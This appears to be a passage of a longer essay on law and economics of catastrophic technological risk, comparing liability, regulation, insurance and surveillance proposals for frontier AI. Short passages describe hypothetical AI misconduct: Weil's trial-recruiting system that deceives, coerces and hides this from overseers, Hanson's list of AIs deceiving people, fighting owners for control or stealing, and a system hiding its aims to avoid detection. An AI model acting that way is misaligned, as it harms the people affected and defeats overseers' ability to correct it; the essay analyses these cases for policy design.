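In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) tries to specify which catastrophes punishment would fail to deter, a question Sunstein's principle leaves open. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were grey because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

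His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He describes that condition as follows:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
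- The world has no reliable way to solve its coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

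Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilization at any cost the "apocalyptic residual". Even the certainty of being caught and punished would not deter all of them. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could destroy a city, civilization could not survive. He estimates that reforming half of them would reduce the risk by perhaps only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone.

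Other catastrophes in his paper do not need the same kind of law. He imagines global warming several times worse than it really is, caused by vast numbers of people who each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money and convenience. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, so states can hold polluters accountable afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. Punishment after the act could therefore work against even a civilization-wide danger, provided that the harm accumulates slowly from many small acts, that the people responsible want to avoid the penalty, and that enough states agree to impose one.

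Domestic law, whether it acts before or after harm, would do little about a weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, because the states would be the danger. It would also be of little use against an accident like the strangelet disaster if everyone, including the regulator, had wrongly concluded that the experiment was safe.

Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that if states wait until a black ball comes into view, there might not be time to act. If a blogger worked out how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon that anyone could make, somebody might use it within hours or days, while a system able to stop every attempt would take years to build. The superpowers had decades of warning about nuclear war and still managed only limited disarmament.

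Some of the measures he suggests are modest. Governments could require licences for amateur genetic engineering and run background checks on staff in certain laboratories. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. These measures resemble New Mexico's certification of blasters, and they would protect only against dangers that somebody had already imagined.

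### The power needed to prevent it

Bostrom thinks states would need to watch everyone to stop unforeseen dangers. In a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and reports suspicious activity to an official, who can send a drone or the police. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, he argues, the savings on ordinary crime might cover it. He also expects that, after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

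Bostrom does not recommend this system. He says that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if an oppressive ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival state left to demonstrate a better way of living. He does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger, which matters because a worldwide tyranny might be as irreversible as the disasters the system was meant to prevent. The argument that humanity gets no second trial with a black ball may therefore apply to a world government too.

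Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, thinks the greater threat is the government. He argues that a global sovereign with modern technology, convinced that it was saving mankind, would be more likely to endanger humanity's future than separate nations would. He also thinks people who propose global governance underrate the benefits of division. Separate governments, he argues, are less prone to groupthink, can back one another up if one fails, and are easier for their citizens to hold to account. This argument is persuasive for dangers that one country can handle alone, but much less so for a virus that a single careless country could release on all the others.

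Adam Thierer applied a similar argument to AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), a paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He thought control by a global regulator was unwise and unlikely to work, and that calls for a pause were futile because many nations would never give up capabilities their adversaries were developing. He preferred continuous communication and coordination among governments, developers and professional bodies. This would be less intrusive than mass surveillance, but it would not stop a developer who had heard the warnings and decided to go ahead. Thierer's doubts about feasibility also don't settle whether states should accept strict controls if their rivals would accept them too.

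In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) thinks that states should act first against catastrophe, and that they might. He learned as a child the libertarian lesson that all government rests on violence, and he still accepts much of it. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, he would normally leave the matter to them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, cities and countries can try different laws. But he believes a superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet, so he considers it a matter for treaties.

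He wants governments to collect the expensive specialized chips that train and run large AI systems in a limited number of data centres, and to allow their use only under international supervision. He argues that a partial ban would achieve almost nothing, because closing 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the victims. If a country built an unsupervised data centre and diplomacy failed, he thinks the treaty countries should be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons, even in North Korea. He rejects private violence against AI companies because other researchers and investors would take over the work.

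Yudkowsky defends such force on the grounds that good law makes it predictable and avoidable. People who know the rules can obey them and be left alone, whereas nobody can plan around vigilantes. One commenter on the essay agreed that predictability is valuable but denied that it is particular to states, citing the English Parliament's fight against a king who was violating established norms. A reader from Russia described laws so broad that everyone has broken them, which lets officials punish whomever they choose. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to well-functioning states, but a worldwide ban would also need enforcement by states that function badly.

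His proposal still requires much less intrusion than Bostrom's panopticon. Dangerous AI currently requires scarce and expensive equipment, unlike the imaginary bomb made of glass and batteries, so inspectors can watch data centres without watching people's homes. The power a state needs to prevent a disaster depends largely on how many people could cause it and how visibly they would have to prepare. If developers learned to train equally capable systems on ordinary computers, enforcing the ban would require something closer to surveillance of the whole population.

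Yudkowsky points out that rivals can cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear non-proliferation despite hating each other. Bostrom draws a gloomier lesson from the same period, because both governments recognized the danger but kept most of their weapons. The history supports both views. The superpowers agreed to keep the bomb from other countries, but a ban on superintelligence would require the leading states to give something up themselves.

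### Acting on estimates nobody can check

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, object to basing any of this on current estimates of the danger. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that forecasters have no past cases to count, as critics of Soares's insurance scheme also noted, and no theory of AI comparable to the physics astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no good evidence that anyone's judgement is reliable on a question like this. They also invoke the principle, from political philosophy, that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

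In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply published by Lawfare, law professor Tokson (2024) argues that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. Tokson recommends maximin when a new technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe. He concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judged that AI's lost benefits outweighed its harms, but he denies that uncertainty alone is a reason to do nothing.

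Tokson also argues that the estimates can be based on precedent. A forecaster can break the path to extinction by AI into stages, use precedents to estimate the probability of each, and multiply the results. Machines already surpass people at chess and Go, which bears on whether they will one day do so at everything. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data instead, which bears on whether a more capable system would do what its makers intended. For what such a system might do to people, Tokson points to the extinction of other species, which has run at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

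Dividing the problem into stages shows where people disagree, but it does not remove the uncertainty. If a forecaster gives each of these three stages a probability between 10 and 80 per cent, given the stages before it, the probability of all three could be anything from 0.1 to about 51 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably say that a range this wide is no basis for choosing between a reporting duty and a worldwide ban. The precedents are also only loosely comparable, because humans evolved in competition with the species they drove to extinction, while companies design and train AI systems.

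Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the probability of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers they surveyed gave such an answer, depending on how the question was worded. That is a striking amount of worry among people who build the technology, even if it isn't clearly a majority, but it doesn't show that they are good at forecasting extinction.

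The principle about reasonable disagreement does not by itself show that the state must hold back. Reasonable people can reject both the belief that advanced AI will kill everyone and the belief that it is safe, and developers who go ahead impose the consequences of the second belief on everyone else. Opponents of regulation also need the premise that restricting developers is worse, or requires more justification, than exposing bystanders to a disputed danger. Libertarians disagreed on that point, as the dispute over Nozick's treatment of risk showed.

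Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that would be worthwhile across a range of estimates of the danger, including estimates close to zero. Better defences against pandemics would meet that test, because pandemics happen with or without AI. A halt to AI development would not, because it would give up large benefits for nothing if the danger turned out to be negligible.

### Which premises are factual

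Evidence could in principle settle several factual questions in the case for acting first: whether a technology can kill billions of people, whether smaller accidents would give warning, how many people are willing to cause a catastrophe, how a given licence or treaty would affect them, and how often governments abuse the powers they acquire in emergencies. These questions are hard to test because some of the answers may become known only when it is too late to use them.

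No experiment could determine how much the lives of future generations count compared with those of people alive now, and the weight given to them accounts for the difference between Posner's $600 trillion and a figure a million times larger. Nor could an experiment determine how much privacy people should give up for a given reduction in danger, or whether the developer or the regulator should have to prove its case when the evidence is poor. Choosing maximin over another rule is also partly a value judgment, because it means being willing to give up likely benefits to avoid the worst outcome.

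Some premises combine a prediction with a value judgment. Bostrom's hypothesis is partly a prediction about technology, but he set its threshold for devastation by asking what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government. A reader who fears those institutions more than he does could accept all his predictions about technology and still want a higher threshold.

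## Economic models of liability and regulation

Economists who model accidents usually set aside the dispute over whether anyone can estimate a danger, and assume that the probability and amount of harm are known. They then work out which law would lead people to take the right precautions, meaning those that cost less than the harm they prevent on average.

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, used this approach in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) to compare making people pay for harm with regulating their conduct beforehand. The paper and its more mathematical companion, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), appeared in journals in 1984.

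### Four factors

Shavell's comparison depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the person carrying out the activity, so it works well when that person understands the danger better than officials do. In Shavell's example, a man cuts down a tree in his backyard, and no agency would know how likely the tree was to hit the neighbour's garage. But officials need no special insight to forbid speeding past a school, and they may know more than a company about a danger that only epidemiologists or ecologists can assess.

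A defendant's ability to pay matters because a judgment-proof defendant has little to lose in court. A hotel fire or dam collapse can easily cost more than the owner of the hotel or dam has.

Liability also deters less if victims are unlikely to sue. They may be unable to trace the harm to its source, as when a man with lung cancer cannot tell whether it came from his workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. The harm may also appear decades later, or affect so many people so slightly that none of them thinks it worth suing over.

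The last factor is administrative cost. Liability has an advantage here because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to visit the careful as well as the careless. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. The Brooklyn garage owner's suit, still unresolved more than six years after the blast, suggests how costs can grow that high.

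Shavell thought the law broadly fitted these factors. It mostly leaves ordinary accidents between neighbours to lawsuits, and regulates health and environmental hazards. The factors are harder to apply when they conflict. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) probably knows its own systems better than any regulator, which favours liability. But the developer could not pay for a catastrophe caused by one of those systems, which favours regulation.

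### A firm that could not pay

Suppose a firm has $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, for which a court would certainly hold it liable.

Expected harm: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

Expected payment by the firm: 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

The firm can halve the probability of the accident by spending $100 million a year. This would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, for a net social gain of $400 million. But the firm's own expected payment would fall by only $5 million, so it does not take the precaution, even if its managers are well informed and mean no harm.

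Limited assets distort the firm's decision to run the business as well as its decision about safety. If the activity earned a profit of $200 million a year, the firm would run it because it expects to pay only $10 million a year for accidents. If outsiders gained nothing from the activity, society would lose $800 million a year on average. Requiring the precaution would halve that loss. The firm would still expect to keep $95 million a year after paying for the precaution and accidents, so it would carry on despite the remaining $500 million a year in expected harm.

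The same problem can arise under the negligence rule even when a firm is rich. A firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how much to produce. Shavell notes that this matters more when more harm remains despite reasonable care. Strict liability makes a firm count all the harm if it has enough money to pay for it. This is an economic reason for the rule New York adopted in *Spano*.

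*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on frontier AI, describes an effect in the other direction. The economist T. Randolph Beard argued that limited assets can make precautions cheaper, because a court cannot later take money that a firm has already spent on safety. In theory, a poor firm might even spend too much on precautions. For the $10 billion firm, the effect is worth only $50,000 a year, because the $100 million it spends would otherwise have been at risk in an accident that now has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year.

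A regulator could order the firm to take the precaution. But suppose the regulator has misjudged the cost, and the precaution actually costs $600 million a year. The order then costs society $100 million a year more than it saves. The regulator can ask the firm for the true cost, but a firm that wants to avoid the expense has a reason to exaggerate.

The order can be worth issuing even if the regulator might be wrong about the precaution's cost. If the regulator thinks the cost is equally likely to be $100 million or $600 million, the order gains $400 million half the time and loses $100 million the other half, for an average gain of $150 million. Doing nothing is the better choice only if the regulator is more than 80 per cent sure of the higher cost. A mistake about the danger can also reverse the result. If the chance of an accident is really 1 in 10,000, the precaution prevents only $50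 million of expected harm, which is less than even the lower cost.

### Using liability and regulation together

Shavell turns this conflict between weak incentives and poor information into a formal model. Each party chooses how much to spend on care, x, which reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident happens, it causes harm h. The best level of care minimizes the total cost to society:

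x + p(x)h

A party that faces only liability instead minimizes its own cost:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that someone sues after an accident, y is the party's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If a suit is certain and the party can pay in full, the two expressions are the same and the party takes the right amount of care. If either condition fails, it takes too little, although more dangerous parties still take more care until the harm exceeds their assets.

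The regulator in the model knows how harm varies across the group but not how much harm each party would cause, so it must set one standard for everyone. The best it can do is require the care suited to the average harm, which makes the safest parties spend too much on care and lets the most dangerous spend too little.

When the law uses both regulation and liability, every party must meet a safety standard and is still liable for harm. The more dangerous parties spend more on safety than the standard requires because they fear lawsuits. The regulator can therefore lower the standard and spare the safest parties some needless expense.

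Shavell illustrates this with parties who are equally likely to cause any amount of harm between $10,000 and $100,000. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard requires each of them to spend $86.12 on care. The results of adding liability depend on the parties' assets and the chance of a suit:

| Assets | Chance of a suit | Better if only one is used | Best standard if both are used | Who spends more because of the standard |
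|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Parties that would cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | Everyone |

In the first two cases, using both is better than using either alone. In the third, a party that has an accident expects to pay at most $30,000, half of its assets. This is too little to make anyone exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing. If every victim sued and every party could pay, liability alone would be ideal.

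The $10 billion firm is much closer to the third case, since its assets would cover only 1 per cent of the harm. If the harm were human extinction, there would also be no chance of a suit. Such a firm should still face liability, because a real AI company could also cause many smaller harms for which it could easily pay. Shavell's model omits this possibility, since each party in it can cause an accident of only one size.

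Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that the parties do not. In his example, parties with $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued expect a hidden feature of their activity to add $10,000 to the harm. If the regulator knows that the feature adds $20,000, the best standard under joint use rises from $70 to $81. If it knows that the feature adds nothing, it should set no standard, because the parties overestimate the harm and already take enough care. A government with better information than the companies may therefore have reason not to regulate them.

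### How a weak safety rule can backfire

In Shavell's model, each party controls its own risk, but several companies may contribute to the safety of one AI product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026) models a "generalist", which makes a general-purpose AI system, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a use such as medicine.

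In the simplest version, the generalist brings the system to a safety level g and the specialist then raises it to s. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. If δ is the generalist's share, their profits are:

Generalist: δs − g²

Specialist: (1 − δ)s − (s − g)²

The squared terms are the costs of making the system safer. With no regulation and an equal split, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, bringing it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

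Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The generalist can then stop spending on safety, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist makes all the safety investment and is left with a profit of about 0.005, barely enough to stay. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

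Safety can fall by more than the drop from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, Laufer and colleagues' formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and that a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by nearly a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist prefers to act as it would without a minimum. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot make the product less safe, provided the companies stay in business. In their model, the minimum of 0.49 still backfires when the companies bargain over their shares after learning the rule.

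If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the generalist and 1.0 from the finished product, safety doubles and, with an equal split, each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not have reached this result by promise alone, because once the generalist had spent its money, the specialist would have earned more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5. The rule makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

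In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but asks nothing of suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. He adds that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. The headline of Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is therefore too broad. The finding applies to minimum safety standards that firms would have met anyway and that fall wholly or mainly on the companies adapting the technology. To tell whether its minimum was weak in this sense, a regulator would need to know how safe the product would have been without the rule, which may be hard to find out.

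The result also depends on customers paying for safety. The model includes no injured bystanders or lawsuits. If customers would pay nothing extra to protect strangers from a catastrophe, companies in the model would provide no such protection without a rule, so a required minimum could not reduce it. Backfiring is therefore a more serious concern for the accuracy of a medical chatbot than for the risk that an AI system might help someone make a weapon.

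### Known probabilities and rational firms

Shavell lets parties misjudge the amount of harm, but everyone in his model knows how much a precaution reduces the probability of an accident. Disagreement about that probability can keep liability from inducing enough precaution, even when a firm has unlimited money. Suppose the firm in the earlier example could pay the full $1 trillion but believed that the chance of an accident was 1 in 100,000. It would expect to pay $10 million a year and would value the precaution at $5 million, as the firm with only $10 billion did. Requiring it to hold more assets or buy insurance, two common remedies for the judgment-proof problem, would help only if an insurer thought an accident was more likely than the firm did and charged accordingly.

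Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar problem with taxes meant to make developers bear the social cost of AI. The taxes do not produce the best outcome when people disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. Their alternative relies on testing an AI system before deciding whether to release it, so the regulator can learn about the risk.

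The models also assume that firms calculate correctly and act accordingly. Real firms cannot fully control their employees, as Shavell acknowledges, and they may be racing one another. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that models such a race. One of their proposals, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, is to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue safety as well as new capabilities. Shavell's model cannot assess that policy because its parties do not compete.

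Shavell also idealizes the regulator, which lacks information but tries to minimize the total cost to society. He concedes that interest groups influence actual regulation, and he claims only a very approximate match between his theory and the law. If an industry could persuade its regulator to set a favorable standard, the advantage of using both liability and regulation might disappear. The algebra cannot show how often that happens, or how strongly real firms respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

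The models also do not settle who should bear a loss. If a precaution would cost a firm $600 million and prevent $500 million of expected harm to its neighbours, the models imply that the firm should not take it, even though the firm could never compensate the neighbours for the harm. Nozick would have objected that the neighbours had not agreed to be exposed to this danger, and a larger total benefit would not have met his objection.

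## Making liability work for harm no one could pay for

Under ordinary liability, the $10 billion firm expects to pay only $10 million a year for the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, although the expected harm is $1 billion a year. One response is to have a regulator make up the difference. Another is to change liability so that the firm pays for the catastrophe while it still can. Soares wanted to collect the money in advance. Other writers would collect it after smaller accidents, because they expect that a firm dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe will probably first cause harm that leads to an ordinary lawsuit.

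### Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil sets out the most developed proposal in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Tort law lets people sue for injuries other than broken contracts. Weil would make AI developers strictly liable, add punitive damages when an accident could easily have been a catastrophe, and require developers to carry insurance.

Weil wants strict liability because negligence would be hard to prove. The victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems safe. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he added that courts usually consider only a narrow question in negligence suits. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether his trip was worth the risk. He wants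 courts to treat training and releasing AI systems with unpredictable capabilities as "abnormally dangerous", the category that already covers blasting.

To illustrate the punitive damages, he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and conceals this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, with average harm of $1 trillion:

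Expected catastrophic harm: 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Punitive damages for each participant: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

This award makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if such a lawsuit was certain. If the chance of a lawsuit was one in four, the developer would have expected to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk, and the jury would have to award $8 billion to correct for that.

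The $10 billion firm shows how much depends on the frequency of such accidents. Courts would need to charge it $1 billion a year on average:

One accident in 20 years: 20 × $1 billion = $20 billion per award

One accident in 5 years: 5 × $1 billion = $5 billion per award

The firm cannot pay the first award, which is twice its assets, but it can pay the second. With one accident every five years, if the $100 million precaution that halves the chance of catastrophe also halved the number of smaller accidents, the firm would want to take it, because its expected awards would fall by $500 million a year. If the business earned only $200 million a year, the firm would close it, because even with the precaution it would owe an average of $500 million a year.

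The smaller accidents must also have the same causes as the catastrophe. Suppose the firm finds a cheap way to halve the smaller accidents while the catastrophe stays as likely as before. If juries keep awarding $5 billion, the firm's expected bill drops by half and the public is no safer from the catastrophe. To restore the original expected bill, juries would have to award $10 billion, which is everything the firm has. Weil proposes putting more of the punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. The deceptive trial recruiter would qualify, but a billing error presumably would not.

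Weil admits that the scheme fails if developers can be confident that no such accident will happen before the catastrophe. He told AXRP that he does not know how likely these accidents are. He can imagine a system that scams people online to gather resources and is then shut down, or one whose only goal is to finish its task, even if it is caught afterwards. But a system able to hide its aims until it could succeed would lead to no lawsuit. He also points out that the scheme can work even if companies never pay damages, because a firm that expects large awards has a reason to prevent the accidents.

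American law would have to change considerably. Weil thinks courts could call AI development abnormally dangerous without departing far from precedent, although he doesn't expect them to. Punitive damages are a bigger obstacle. Courts generally require malice or recklessness and, on constitutional grounds, resist awards that are a high multiple of ordinary damages, such as the multiple of 200 in the clinical trial. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for harm that escapes liability, but courts did not follow them. Weil therefore looks mainly to legislatures for these changes.

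### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a simpler scheme in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson worries about this less than many people do, and he wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger was high and cost little if it was low. He reasoned that for every extreme case there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to escape its owners' control and fails. His formula for the damages is:

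D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed amount above zero and F a multiplier above one, and lawmakers would choose both. N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It had a wide scope of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
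- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose M is $1 million and a jury finds that three conditions contributed to the harm in Weil's clinical trial. With F set at 3, the damages are $11 million × 3³, or $297 million. With F at 6, they are about $2.4 billion, close to Weil's figure. If the jury decides that the system's wide scope of tasks also contributed, the damages with F at 6 rise to about $14.3 billion. Under this formula, the jury doesn't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but a great deal of money depends on each yes-or-no answer.

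Weil objects that many of these conditions are matters of degree and that Hanson has no good reason to weight them equally. He would rather have juries estimate the risk itself, however roughly, with help from each side's experts. Errors would matter little if the estimates were too high as often as too low, because developers respond to the award they expect. He would still welcome a better formula, which a legislature could write into law.

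Both schemes can produce awards far larger than the victims' losses. A participant who receives $20.1 million for a $100,000 injury is much better off than before the injury, and lawyers would have a strong incentive to describe every accident as a near miss. Hanson later suggested spreading much of the money beyond the people harmed, which would reduce the windfall without reducing what the developer pays.

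### Tort law as the centrepiece or the gap-filler

Weil wrote partly in reply to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), in which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They value it because it already applies to AI companies, can adapt to each case, and is less exposed than a single agency to regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation by the firms it is meant to restrain. But if they had to pick one, they would probably choose regulation, because victims may never discover that an AI system was involved, cases can take years, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

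Weil accepts the last point as a description of current law and offers his punitive damages as the remedy. He also argues that regulators have an information problem at least as severe as the jury's. Before anything has gone wrong, they must decide how dangerous a system is and what its developer should do about it, whereas a jury can learn from how the system failed. Under strict liability, a developer also gains from inventing new precautions, while a regulator can usually require only known ones.

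This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against duties to test systems or report accidents, which a regulator can impose without knowing how to make AI safe.

The two sides also disagree about innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage work that benefits outsiders more than it endangers them, because developers would pay for the harm without being paid for the benefit. Weil would subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replied in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a general subsidy would not solve the problem. If a user asks for code that is probably harmless but could be misused, a developer facing strict liability still has a reason to refuse, however large its general subsidy. Only a subsidy for that particular capability, in those circumstances, would change its decision,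 and he doubts that any government could run such a programme.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can make a developer less careful than negligence would when the harm is larger than its assets. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion might cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programmes, and its expected loss under strict liability is its $5 billion multiplied by the remaining risk:

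| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected loss under strict liability | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme. Under a negligence rule, it chooses the advanced programme if it is confident that a court would accept that as reasonable care, because spending $50 million then frees it from liability. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also encourage the comprehensive programme, but on these figures even complete freedom from liability would not be worth $200 million to a developer with only $5 billion to lose. Moving from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one would save society $800 million in expected harm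 and cost an extra $150 million.

Under Weil's punitive damages, a developer that creates more risk pays more, which avoids this difficulty until the awards exceed the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. If a court ordered the $10 billion firm to pay $20 billion, the firm would have little left to lose and a good reason to rush out its next product.

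Ramakrishnan also worries that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own systems. Weil's scheme might make this worse, since a memo showing that an accident nearly became a catastrophe could multiply the damages by 200. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for these dangers, but doubts that any change to liability would be enough. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and he called for independent parties with legal power to check developers' work before anyone was harmed.

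Weil concedes several gaps in his approach. Courts in one country may be unable to collect from a developer in another, and a treaty on enforcing foreign judgments may not be feasible. A company may be unable to keep a hostile government from stealing its models. Some harms also have no suitable defendant. For example, if one company publishes a model, foreign competitors learn from it, and a third company then rushes and causes an accident, no court would hold the first company liable. Weil accepts that such cases may need some direct regulation.

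### When insurance makes firms safer

How liability affects a company's behavior depends on what the company believes about its own product. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to release AI are those that most underestimate its dangers. Weil relies on compulsory insurance to correct this, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger. A developer that could neither afford the policy nor persuade investors to put up the money instead could not deploy the system.

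Insurance also makes larger awards collectible. Weil told AXRP that the biggest policies seemed to cover around $10 billion. Such a policy and the $10 billion firm's own assets would together just cover a $20 billion award, though paying it would leave the firm with nothing. The same policy would cover only 1% of the $1 trillion catastrophe. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a payout, the insurer would charge about $10 million a year plus its costs, while the expected harm is $1 billion.

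A firm may become less careful when an insurer pays for its accidents. Whether it does depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose an insurer covers the $5 billion awards that come once in five years, for a premium of about $1 billion a year. If the insurer can verify that the firm has taken the $100 million precaution, it can halve the premium, and the firm gains by being careful. If it cannot verify this, the premium stays the same and the firm saves $100 million by skipping the precaution.

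Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers often act as private regulators, but that some researchers think people overstate how well insurers monitor their customers. Insurers may also refuse to cover dangers whose size nobody knows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the 2025 article that discussed Beard's argument, argues that insurers have the most room to reduce risk where firms are judgment-proof, compete hard or misjudge the dangers they create. It says insurers' success depends on the kind of risk and on how the insurance market is organized. It concludes that insurers have the potential to reduce risk from frontier AI, but that this would require government intervention.

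Better records would help both insurers and courts. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to check their claims or establish who is liable. They propose documentation requirements that draw on those in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends much the same measures as Weil for some uses of AI: strict liability, compulsory insurance, and wider punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure.

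### Capped liability for nuclear power

The United States has combined compulsory insurance with limited liability for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the act as later amended, the operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all such operators contribute to a common pool, up to a fixed amount for each reactor. The industry owes nothing beyond that, so the public bears the remaining risk unless Congress provides money.

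A pool of this kind makes more money available to victims and gives each operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety, but it may do little to deter a catastrophe. Suppose ten firms like the $10 billion one each promise $5 billion towards any accident that one of them causes, and owe nothing beyond that. The pool holds $50 billion, or 5 per cent of the $1 trillion of harm. If one firm takes the $100 million precaution, its own expected payment falls by $2.5 million a year, and the other nine save a total of $22.5 million. Even if all ten firms shared the cost, the precaution would not be worth it to them, although it prevents $500 million of expected harm.

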